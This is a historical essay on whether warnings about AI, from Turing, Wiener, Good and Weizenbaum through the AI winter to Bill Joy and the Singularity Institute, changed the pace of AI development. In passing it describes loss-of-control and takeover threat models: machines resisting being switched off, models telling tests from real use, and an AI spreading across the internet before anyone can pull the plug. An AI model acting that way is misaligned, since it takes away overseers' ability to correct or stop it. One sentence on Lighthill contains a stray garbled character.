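# Whether warnings about AI have changed the pace of its development, and how those who gave them are remembered

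## Who warned about AI, and what influence on its pace would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought from people, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing a program. A few companies and institutes, which people in the field call laboratories, build the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The frontier is the most capable AI built by a given date, and its pace is how fast it advances.

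Some people have urged restraint in developing AI, either in public or only inside the organisation that employs them. The term "cautionary voice" covers both. It is hard to tell whether they changed the pace of development, partly because they wanted different things and partly because "influence" can mean anything from prompting a newspaper headline to bringing about an international treaty.

### Three groups of cautionary voices

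One group fears that capable AI will escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

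The mathematician Olle Häggström lays out the reasoning behind the fear in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). The argument is that people can build a machine that far exceeds them in the abilities that matter for taking power, that they may do so fairly soon, and that unless they take care to align its goals with human values, it may pursue something else at human expense. The last claim depends on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself and gather resources, and so to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the argument mathematically. People who accept it mostly call their field AI safety. They want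 research on alignment, and some also want slower progress.

Some critics focus on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or policing, deepfakes, lost privacy, the use of artists' work without consent, and the energy that training consumes. Their field is usually called AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety as a problem of control and ethics as a problem of justice. If a hiring program marks women down, a safety researcher would tend to ask whether its designers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher would ask whose past decisions supplied the data, who answers for the result, and whether the applicants had any say. The ethics approach leads to audits, regulation and a voice for the people affected. Such rules might slow the development of frontier AI, though that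 need not be their purpose.

Doubters question whether AI will deliver what its makers promise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms, laws and habits adapt slowly. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, incoherent. They cite a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The data it learned from included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody can know in advance. Doubters count as cautionary voices when they draw a practical lesson from such cases, for instance that a hospital should hold off on using a program like this.

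Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because it concerns how slowly those methods are put to use. A new record on an AI test therefore does not by itself refute them, but rapid adoption in work where errors have serious consequences would count against them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the loss-of-control side, disputes both their claim that AI will spread slowly and their claim that there are limits on how fast it can progress.

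The groups have no fixed borders. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* puts Timnit Gebru and Kate Crawford, who write about present harms, in one cluster with the doubters Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell, since all of them worry about what powerful people will do with AI. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* leaves out the doubters, and its third faction is the "warriors", who speak of national security and competition with China. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would remove the border between safety and ethics by counting any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They think the definition matters because a field's boundaries help determine who works with whom and whom politicians consult as an expert.

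### Where the groups conflict

The loudest dispute is over attention. Critics who focus on AI's present harms say talk of extinction draws money, talent and public concern away from people AI is hurting now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They pair it with the scoping argument, a complaint from the engineering side that a call for justice or inclusion, however right, may give an engineer nothing definite to build.

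Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, found that calls for the other side to leave the debate came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected the two camps to be equally hostile. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports a similar imbalance. They used a language model to help sort some 3,500 research papers and found that 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers rejected the other field's framing outright, a total of 32 papers. But 95.4% of the papers neither engage with the other field in any depth nor combine its concerns with their own. Much of this is probably ordinary specialisation, since there is little reason to discuss the dispute in a paper on image recognition.

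If attention is fixed, whatever AI safety gains, AI ethics loses. But alarm about one danger might also make people take the whole subject more seriously, and Häggström points out that ethics could then gain attention overall. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed the greater worry throughout. In one of the three experiments, readers of those headlines seemed to rate the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but a larger, later experiment did not repeat the result. This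 is decent evidence about public opinion. It is little evidence about foundations with fixed budgets or parliamentary committees with limited time, where the distraction argument is more plausible.

The disagreement over remedies matters more for the pace of AI. People who expect a machine to slip out of control want to act before anyone builds it, while those who think harm comes from use can wait and regulate the use. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence will make things much worse, and governments should focus on making society resilient. People who fear AI also disagree among themselves. Some of them, according to *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, want to push ahead with research on human-level AI because they see no other way to develop the tools for aligning it, but others call that reckless.

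### How a frontier model comes to exist

Building a frontier model takes money and staff, and warnings may affect the supply of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor who believes a warning may stay away, or may conclude that anything so powerful must be worth owning. A researcher who takes the danger seriously may turn down a job at an AI developer, or may accept it to work on safeguards.

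The laboratory also needs training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model) and specialised chips to perform them. A government can act on a warning directly by limiting who may buy the chips or how large a training run may be. Meanwhile, workers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, and may filter out dangerous knowledge.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Managers who heed a warning before pretraining starts can postpone it or make it smaller. Once it is over, they can only decide what to do with the model.

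Further training then makes this raw model useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer. Much recent progress has come from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so a halt to pretraining alone would not stop the most advanced AI from improving.

Developers test the model between rounds of training and again before release. A bad result is the most obvious reason for a delay, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the world, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A laboratory can publish the model for anyone to download, sell access over the internet, limit access to a few chosen customers, or keep the model for its own staff. A model kept in-house can still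 help its makers build the next one, so delaying a release does not necessarily slow progress at the frontier. Withholding a model does more to slow rivals who would have trained smaller models on its answers, a technique known as distillation.

### Four degrees of influence

It helps to separate four things that people mean when they say that a warning had influence. The examples are invented.

The least demanding sense of influence is being heard. A professor might warn in a newspaper that AI may one day deceive its makers, and ministers might quote her and television programmes invite her, while every laboratory carries on as planned. Frazier, a law professor, described something similar in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024). He judged the people who warn about AI quite capable of shaping public debate, but saw no sign that they had slowed the technology.

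A warning can also change what researchers study. For example, a foundation director might read a professor's article warning about AI and pay for twenty doctoral students to work on detecting deception in AI models. Five years later, the subject might have textbooks and a yearly conference. This could all happen without public attention and without changing the pace of AI development.

A warning can change one organisation's decision but may not slow the field as a whole. For example, a tester at a laboratory might report that a finished model will help a beginner break into a bank's computers, and the chief executive might then delay the release for three months while engineers add safeguards. Rival laboratories would know nothing of this. How much the delay slows progress at the frontier depends on how close those rivals are and whether they wait too.

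The most demanding degree of influence is a change in the pace of the whole frontier. Suppose the governments of all countries with a leading laboratory agree to cap training compute and enforce the cap. If the best model two years later is only as capable as one that would otherwise have appeared after one year, the warnings that led to the agreement have delayed the frontier by a year.

These degrees of influence require different evidence. Press cuttings will show that the professor was famous, and grant records will show that the students existed. To confirm the tester's three months, one would want the laboratory's internal papers or testimony from someone who was there. Nobody can directly observe whether warnings changed the pace of the whole frontier, because we can't see how fast it would have moved without them.

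### The counterfactual

The influence of a warning, person or organisation is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. If a laboratory plans to release a model in March, receives a warning, and releases it in September, the warning appears to have caused a six-month delay. But if a shortage of chips would have delayed the release until August anyway, the warning accounts for only one month, and if the shortage would have delayed it until September, the warning accounts for none. The chief executive may sincerely give the warning as the reason for the delay in any of these cases.

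The answer also depends on whether we imagine history without the person or without the discovery. Without the tester, a colleague might have found the same fault a week later. In that case the discovery caused the whole delay, but she accounts for only a week of it. The same doubt arises on a larger scale with a founder or a famous scientist, since somebody else might have started the company or written the book.

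A warning about AI can slow its development or speed it up. A speech about machines that could overpower humanity may persuade a minister to regulate them, but it may also convince an investor in the same audience that no other technology matters as much. A worried researcher may found a laboratory so that careful people reach the goal first, and so add another competitor. Schneier on Security remarks that many of the researchers who warn of extinction are going ahead with building AI at full speed. Doubters can also affect the pace in either direction. If people believe them, investors may put in less money, but legislators may also see less need for rules. A single warning can have several of these effects at once, such as delaying one release by a month and bringing the next model forward by two, so its influence on the pace is the net effect.

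### Being remembered

Frazier thinks later generations may honour those who warn about AI as brave forecasters, dismiss them as enemies of progress, or laugh at them as people laugh at those who expected computers to fail at the start of 2000. By his account, earlier sceptics of new technology won admiration when they had foreseen real harm, and lost credibility when the public decided that they were only protecting their own interests. On this view, later generations judge people who give warnings by their accuracy and motives, not by whether anybody acted on the warnings.

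Whether people are remembered for a warning can therefore be unrelated to whether they changed the pace of development. If AI models do begin to deceive their makers, the professor who wrote the newspaper article will appear in the histories, even if no laboratory changed its plans because of her. The tester who delayed a release for three months may appear in none of them, because her report was never made public. If her safeguards prevented the break-ins she predicted, a later reader who finds the report could easily mistake it for a false alarm.

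## Warnings from 1950 to 1980, and how those who gave them are remembered

The first prominent people to warn about AI had helped to create computing. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good thought machines might one day think better than people. Joseph Weizenbaum worried more that people would leave matters of judgement to machines that had none. Over the same decades, other critics attacked the field because they thought it did not work. Some of these critics wrote for the bodies that funded AI research, so changes in funding offer a way to compare the two kinds of warning.

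### Turing on machines taking control

In 1951 Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s supplied the theory of the general-purpose computer, gave a talk about intelligent machines on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. In the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he asked listeners to assume that such machines were possible and to consider what would follow. He expected machines to overtake people soon after they began to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

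In the other talk he said that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Whether this counts as a warning is debatable, because Turing wanted people to build thinking machines and proposed no restraint. He predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and he was plainly teasing them. Neither talk seems to have changed any laboratory's plans.

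### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of the first people to warn about intelligent machines. He had worked during the war on aiming guns and afterwards founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which made him uneasy from the start. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage in which he wrote that its founders could only hand the new science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He thought they could not suppress it, because it belonged to the age and others would develop it anyway.

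For some years Norbert Wiener thought the danger was limited. In a paper from the early 1950s he wrote that machines had no independent will and threatened humanity only as an embodiment of our own stupidities. His 1960 article in *Science* is much darker, apparently because machines had since begun to learn.

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by arguing, against popular belief, that a machine can produce something people have not put into it. His evidence was a program at IBM that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat their programmer with tactics the programmer had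 not foreseen.

Wiener also argued that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but if that takes longer than the machine needs to act, their criticism comes too late. Having a switch does not solve this, because somebody who doesn't know that a machine is going wrong has no reason to turn it off. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body.

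The last part of Wiener's argument is that people may give a machine a goal that differs from what they want. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's graver example was a machine that learns to wage nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could let it learn from real wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. He concluded that where people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

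Wiener also objected to haste in general. He wrote that even someone who thinks knowledge is always better than ignorance cannot assume that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better. But he asked scientists only to use their imagination and keep re-examining where their work was leading, which gave even a sympathetic funder little to act on.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, answered him in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human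 will is an illusion.

This answers part of what Wiener said. He had written about machines dominating people, and had compared them to a clever slave who ends up directing his master, so Samuel had some reason to talk about wills. But the bottle factory example doesn't require a machine with a will. The machine produces a ruinous stock of bottles by applying its rules to the owner's intention. Samuel's phrase about intentions that follow from the programmer's covers the cases that worried Wiener. The two could have agreed that the fault lies with the person who gave the instruction. Whether that person would find out in time remained in dispute, and the passage from Samuel's reply does not address it.

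Wiener had an audience. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said there was definitely a danger of computers someday getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude, and that the danger came essentially from intellectual laziness. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune* magazine, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Samuel continued to disagree, writing in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

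Government funding favored Samuel's side. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), set up an office for computing research. According to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the National Academies' history of the field's funding, this turned AI from a collection of small projects into a large field. At MIT alone, a project with a yearly budget of $2.3 million spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of the office, justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to advanced military command and control. Within four years of Wiener's article, the official reason for funding the research was close to push-button war, the use he had said was most to be feared.

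One laboratory, Samuel's at IBM, did retreat from AI. IBM had been an early supporter, but the National Academies mention an internal report from about 1960 that strongly opposed broad support for the subject. NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, a university column, links IBM's trouble with AI to unhappy shareholders and clients. In the usual version of the story, shareholders asked why the company was paying for games, and customers disliked the idea of machines that might replace them. If that is right, fear of AI's success did slow one company, but it was a commercial fear about jobs, and nothing connects it to Wiener's article. IBM also continued its work on checkers and chess.

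### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. His 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" contains the argument from this period that people now quote most often. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would ever need to make.

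Good added that his argument held provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Timeline of AI safety* quotes this condition along with the argument. He remarked that people seldom raised the point outside science fiction, and he did not say how anyone would make a machine docile.

Good's argument has a gap even before that condition. A machine that can improve its own design may not keep improving quickly, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Good took for granted that the machine's ability would grow faster than the difficulty, and people still argue about whether it would.

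The paper is an odd call for restraint, because Good claims in its first sentence that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. Anyone who believed him in 1965 would have had reason to hurry. It is hard to find a funder at the time who sped up or slowed down work because of the paper, although the founders of later AI organisations did use it.

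### Weizenbaum and the tasks that computers should not have

In 1966 Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out words from what the user typed and turned them into a question or a request to go on. The program understood nothing, but people confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was more shocked that some psychiatrists took ELIZA as a step towards automatic therapy.

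Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) grew out of that experience. Its central claim is that some tasks, such as treating a patient or judging a defendant, call for understanding that comes from living a human life, and that people should not give these tasks to computers even if computers could do them. He extended the argument to some research, and opposed work on speech recognition, for instance, partly because governments could use it to listen in on everybody's conversations.

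John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, reviewed the book that year under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He called it "moralistic and incoherent", but he also made the serious objection that Weizenbaum was asking scientists to give up whole lines of work without a clear rule for which ones. McCarthy thought that moral demands both vehement and vague invite authorities to abuse them. The two men also disagreed about what scientists should refuse to do. McCarthy thought that if listening in on citizens was wrong, it could be forbidden without giving up machines that take dictation. Weizenbaum doubted that society would keep the two uses apart once the machine existed.

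In 1971 DARPA started a programme on speech understanding, the line of research Weizenbaum had named, at $3 million a year. It ended the programme in 1976, the year his book came out, without paying for the planned second stage. The National Academies attribute the decision to problems within the programme rather than to his warning. The agency and the researchers had not fully settled how to test the systems, they quarrelled over the results, and some of the agency's managers decided that the programme had missed its goals. Companies including IBM continued the research, and DARPA returned to it on a large scale in 1984.

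### The critics who said AI did not work

In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined the state of AI for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found early success followed by stagnation. He thought this was because people do not think by following rules. A chess player has a vague awareness of the whole board that draws attention to the squares that matter, while a program has to search through moves using rules of thumb. People can also tell what is essential in a situation from what is incidental without first listing everything in it. Dreyfus said that progress in some areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain, but he did not say that machines could never have these abilities.

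AI researchers were furious. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In its preface he accuses Dreyfus of reviving an old game of inventing curious arguments about AI, and in a chapter titled "Liars?" he asks whether Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had hidden its difficulties. In 1967 a chess program from MIT beat Dreyfus, which delighted his opponents. ARPA seems not to have minded what Dreyfus wrote. It had raised its support for McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford in 1965, and another large AI centre opened at the Stanford Research Institute in 1966.

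In machine translation, by contrast, the funders themselves had asked for the criticism. The field had grown after a 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University, which made headlines about a robot brain that could translate Russian. According to O'Reilly, the computer had translated 49 selected sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. After a decade and roughly $20 million in spending, the government agencies that had paid for the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In 1966 the committee found that computers were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and that the government had no shortage of translators. It saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and recommended funding basic research on language and tools to help translators. American funding for machine translation then dried up for more than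 a decade.

In Britain the main critic was Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, wanted an opinion from outside the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he called his assessment a lay person's view after two months of reading the literature. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he thought that automating factories had brought tangible gains and that using computers had benefited psychology and neurology. He was far more dismissive of research on AI for its own sake, especially research on robots.

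Lighthill's chief technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, it must consider a hundred sequences to look two steps ahead and a million to look six ahead. Methods that work in a toy world with a few blocks on a table therefore tend to fail in a real room. AI researchers knew about this problem, but they і Lighthill disputed whether it could be overcome. The council published the survey with replies from specialists. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes a reply from Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh and had a great deal to lose.

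### How governments cut the money, and what Lighthill had to do with it

The familiar account of the first "AI winter" gets the order of events roughly right: Lighthill wrote his report, the British government stopped funding AI research, the Americans followed, and the winter began. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates it from 1974 to 1980. Both halves of the account need qualifying, however.

In the British case, the historian Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill's apparently independent inquiry a preliminary steer. The Royal Society calls the steer quite a strong one and adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. Agar also mentions the common view that Lighthill's criticisms were a major cause of the slowdown. If the council already doubted that AI deserved the money, though, Lighthill's report may have justified the cuts more than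 it changed the council's mind, and some of the cuts might have come without it.

Agar's evidence that the council steered Lighthill doesn't show that he merely repeated its view. Throughout his career, Agar argues, Lighthill held that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he probably would have disliked the robots whatever anyone had told him. The council may have picked him because it could guess his answer. Its steering also shows only which way it was leaning, not how deep the cuts would have gone if Lighthill had been impressed, or if nobody with his standing had been willing to sign the report.

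In the United States the pressure began earlier. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over DARPA's computing office and gave AI its own budget line, which brought more scrutiny and more demands for reports. That same year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from supporting basic research that had no direct and apparent military use. Its supporters were worried about the Vietnam War and the military's hold over universities, and were not warning that AI would fail or become too capable.

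Lighthill's report added to this. It prompted the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme, and the panel, which included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money from robotics towards research with a definite mission. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots. Lighthill's influence on an American funding decision can therefore be traced, though it was one of several.

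The US government kept funding AI research after 1974 but gave researchers less freedom in how they spent the money. According to the National Academies, DARPA's funding for the leading centres at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not cease or even diminish much. The claim sometimes made that both governments stopped funding undirected AI research in 1974 is therefore only partly right for the United States. In 1983 DARPA announced a further programme with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years, and total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Much of the new money was for applied work.

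### Whether doubt slowed AI more than fear

People who doubted that AI would work influenced more individual decisions than people who feared it would succeed. The doubters can take credit for ending most American machine translation research, a good part of British AI research and the robot work at the Stanford Research Institute. Those who feared AI's success can take credit for, at most, some of IBM's retreat from AI around 1960, and that was probably due to nervous customers.

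The effect of a warning may have depended on its audience as well as its message. ALPAC and Lighthill were answering funders who had asked whether to go on paying, while Turing was talking to radio listeners, and Wiener and Weizenbaum were writing for the general public. Dreyfus was as harsh a doubter as Lighthill, but no funder was waiting for his verdict, and the National Academies' account of the cuts gives him no part in them. Funders also did not always listen to the doubters they consulted. Roberts started the speech programme against the advice of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences.

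The two groups also asked for different things. ALPAC told agencies what to stop buying and what to buy instead. Wiener gave no such instructions. Weizenbaum did, but he asked people to forgo something because it might work, which is a lot to ask of an agency that wants it to work. A funder saves money by believing a doubter, but gives up a capability by believing Wiener or Weizenbaum, and as far as anyone knows, a rival will still acquire it.

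Another explanation is that in 1970 the computers that might take control did not exist, while anyone who asked for a demonstration could see the failures of existing programs. AI researchers' bold predictions had helped to make these failures look worse. According to the National Academies, early successes encouraged those predictions, which turned into excessive claims as they reached the public. Without such promises, Dreyfus and Lighthill would have had much less to attack.

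It is harder to say whether the doubters slowed the frontier of AI as a whole. Research groups lost money and people left the subject, which suggests that they did, but money and talent also moved to other work. In the later 1970s many researchers turned to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. The speech programme that DARPA abandoned also had a lasting influence. While it ran, James and Janet Baker worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon, using a statistical method in which a program learns how likely one word is to follow another. They took this method to IBM, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which sold a dictation program for continuous speech in 1997. The National Academies trace that program back to the work of the early 1970s. According to some scholars, the statistical approach owed much to engineers and statisticians outside AI, whom a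 cut in AI budgets would not have directly affected.

My best reading is that particular lines of research were delayed by some years, but there is no good way to convert that into a delay for AI in general. The main evidence is also limited, because the National Academies relied largely on published accounts and on interviews with leaders of the research centres, who had obvious reasons to think well of public funding.

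### How later writers remember them

Wiener was controversial during his lifetime. Time called him a "stormy petrel" and noted that some detractors thought his interests ranged too widely. His last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, won a National Book Award in 1965, the year after his death. His standing was lower among AI researchers. When the editor of Wiener's papers asked for a comment on one of them, Samuel (1981) drafted a reply that praised the early Wiener as level-headed and accused the later one of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He added that it was an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

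Interest in Wiener revived a little before 2015. Wiener (1949) wrote *The Machine Age*, an essay about smart machines and human labour, for *The New York Times*, but it lay unpublished in MIT's archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012. The newspaper reported on it the following May. Jonah Sinick (2013), in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, told readers of the website LessWrong how closely the 1960 article matched their own worries about AI. In 2016 Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that "we still have not solved it". The Marginalian (2019) returned to *God & Golem* for Wiener's thoughts on machines that make moral decisions. Each of these readers focused on a somewhat different part of Wiener's thinking, usually the part closest to their own concerns.

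Samuel is remembered mainly for his checkers program, which made him a pioneer of machine learning. His reply to Wiener is much less famous, although the only quotation listed under his name in Today in Science History comes from it.

For a long time, Turing's admirers tended to play down his remarks about machines taking control. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called them "comic-strip stuff" in 2004. In 2015 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot read them as gentle mockery of people who panic about AI, though with a serious edge. Others now quote the same lines as a plain warning. Turing had at least considered turning off the power, but in Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, his nephew argues that this will not work, because a machine on the internet will have spread to other computers before anyone can pull the plug.

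Good later changed his mind about his 1965 claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In an autobiographical note of 1998, which James Barrat described in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he recalled the claim and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Few people who quote the 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion mention this change of mind.

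People close to the field or fond of it wrote most of the standard histories of AI, which give more space to the quarrels than to the fear of losing control. Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), the first big history of the subject, has a chapter called "L'Affaire Dreyfus", but it also includes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's explanation of how hard it might be to control machines cleverer than people. Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993) is kinder to Dreyfus than his contemporaries were. Crevier thought that time had borne out some of Dreyfus's criticisms, and that a less aggressive tone might have got them a hearing sooner. He also records Weizenbaum's recollection of being the only member of the AI community willing to be seen eating lunch with Dreyfus. Nils Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) treats Weizenbaum's moral objection as one of several challenges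 the field met.

Lighthill's name now comes up mainly in explanations of the AI winter, although his best-known work was on the flow of fluids. The impression that AI had failed outlasted the funding cuts. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks was still complaining about the "stupid myth" that it had failed, and said AI was around people every second of the day.

Weizenbaum moved back to Berlin, his birthplace, in the 1990s and died in 2008. In 2017 a group of universities and research institutes there opened the publicly funded Weizenbaum Institute, which studies how digital technology changes society. After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, journalists returned to the story of ELIZA and the secretary, as millions of people were now confiding in machines. Weizenbaum is not known to have talked his colleagues out of any line of research, but the institute's researchers now study the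 kind of question he was asking in 1976.

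## How warnings helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI, 2000 to 2015

Weizenbaum had asked his colleagues to leave some research undone, and almost none of them did. In April 2000 Bill Joy made a similar request to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine. Joy had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist, and had worked on software that spread across the early internet, so readers could hardly dismiss him as hostile to technology. Over the next fifteen years, several people who shared his fears about AI founded or funded laboratories to develop it.

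### Bill Joy's call to give up research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his alarm to a conversation in the autumn of 1998 with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with machines. Until then Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. News about electronics built from single molecules then persuaded him that computers in 2030 could be a million times as powerful as the desktop computers of the time. He thought that would be enough computing power for an intelligent robot, and that his own work might be helping to build humanity's replacement.

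Joy was also worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials at the scale of molecules. His main concern about all these technologies was that their products, such as germs or robots, might copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he expected the new technologies to require little more than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of a small group.

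He considered two ways to live with the danger. Humanity could move into space, but it would probably take its problems along, and most people would stay behind. It could also build defensive shields, but he thought these would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. A shield of tiny machines, for example, might attack living things as a faulty immune system attacks the body. That left what he called relinquishment: not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

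Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, a decision that international treaties later built on. He admitted that his own proposal would be harder to carry out. Governments had made those weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and the same discovery might be used to cure a disease or to cause one. Inspectors would have to look inside private firms on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to report their employers. Joy did not list the experiments that should stop, which had also been McCarthy's complaint about Weizenbaum. For the moment he hoped only for a much larger discussion.

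Joy got the discussion he had wanted. That October, Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. No government or company is known to have abandoned a line of research because of Joy's essay. In 2003 the US Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The same law ordered a study of how to develop it responsibly, and the topics listed included self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in building AI. The people who drafted the law had evidently heard worries like Joy's, but they responded with a study and still funded the research.

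In the essay, Joy described how physicists had joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they were afraid Hitler would get one first. The work continued after Germany surrendered, which Joy put down mostly to momentum. He warned that a race over the new technologies would be very hard to end once it had begun.

### An institute that meant to build AI

In July 2000, three months after Joy's essay, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, was 20. The "singularity" was a popular name for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. On its tax forms, quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute declared that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 1965,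 Good had described self-improving machines as a possibility. The institute intended to make one, and began designing a programming language for the job.

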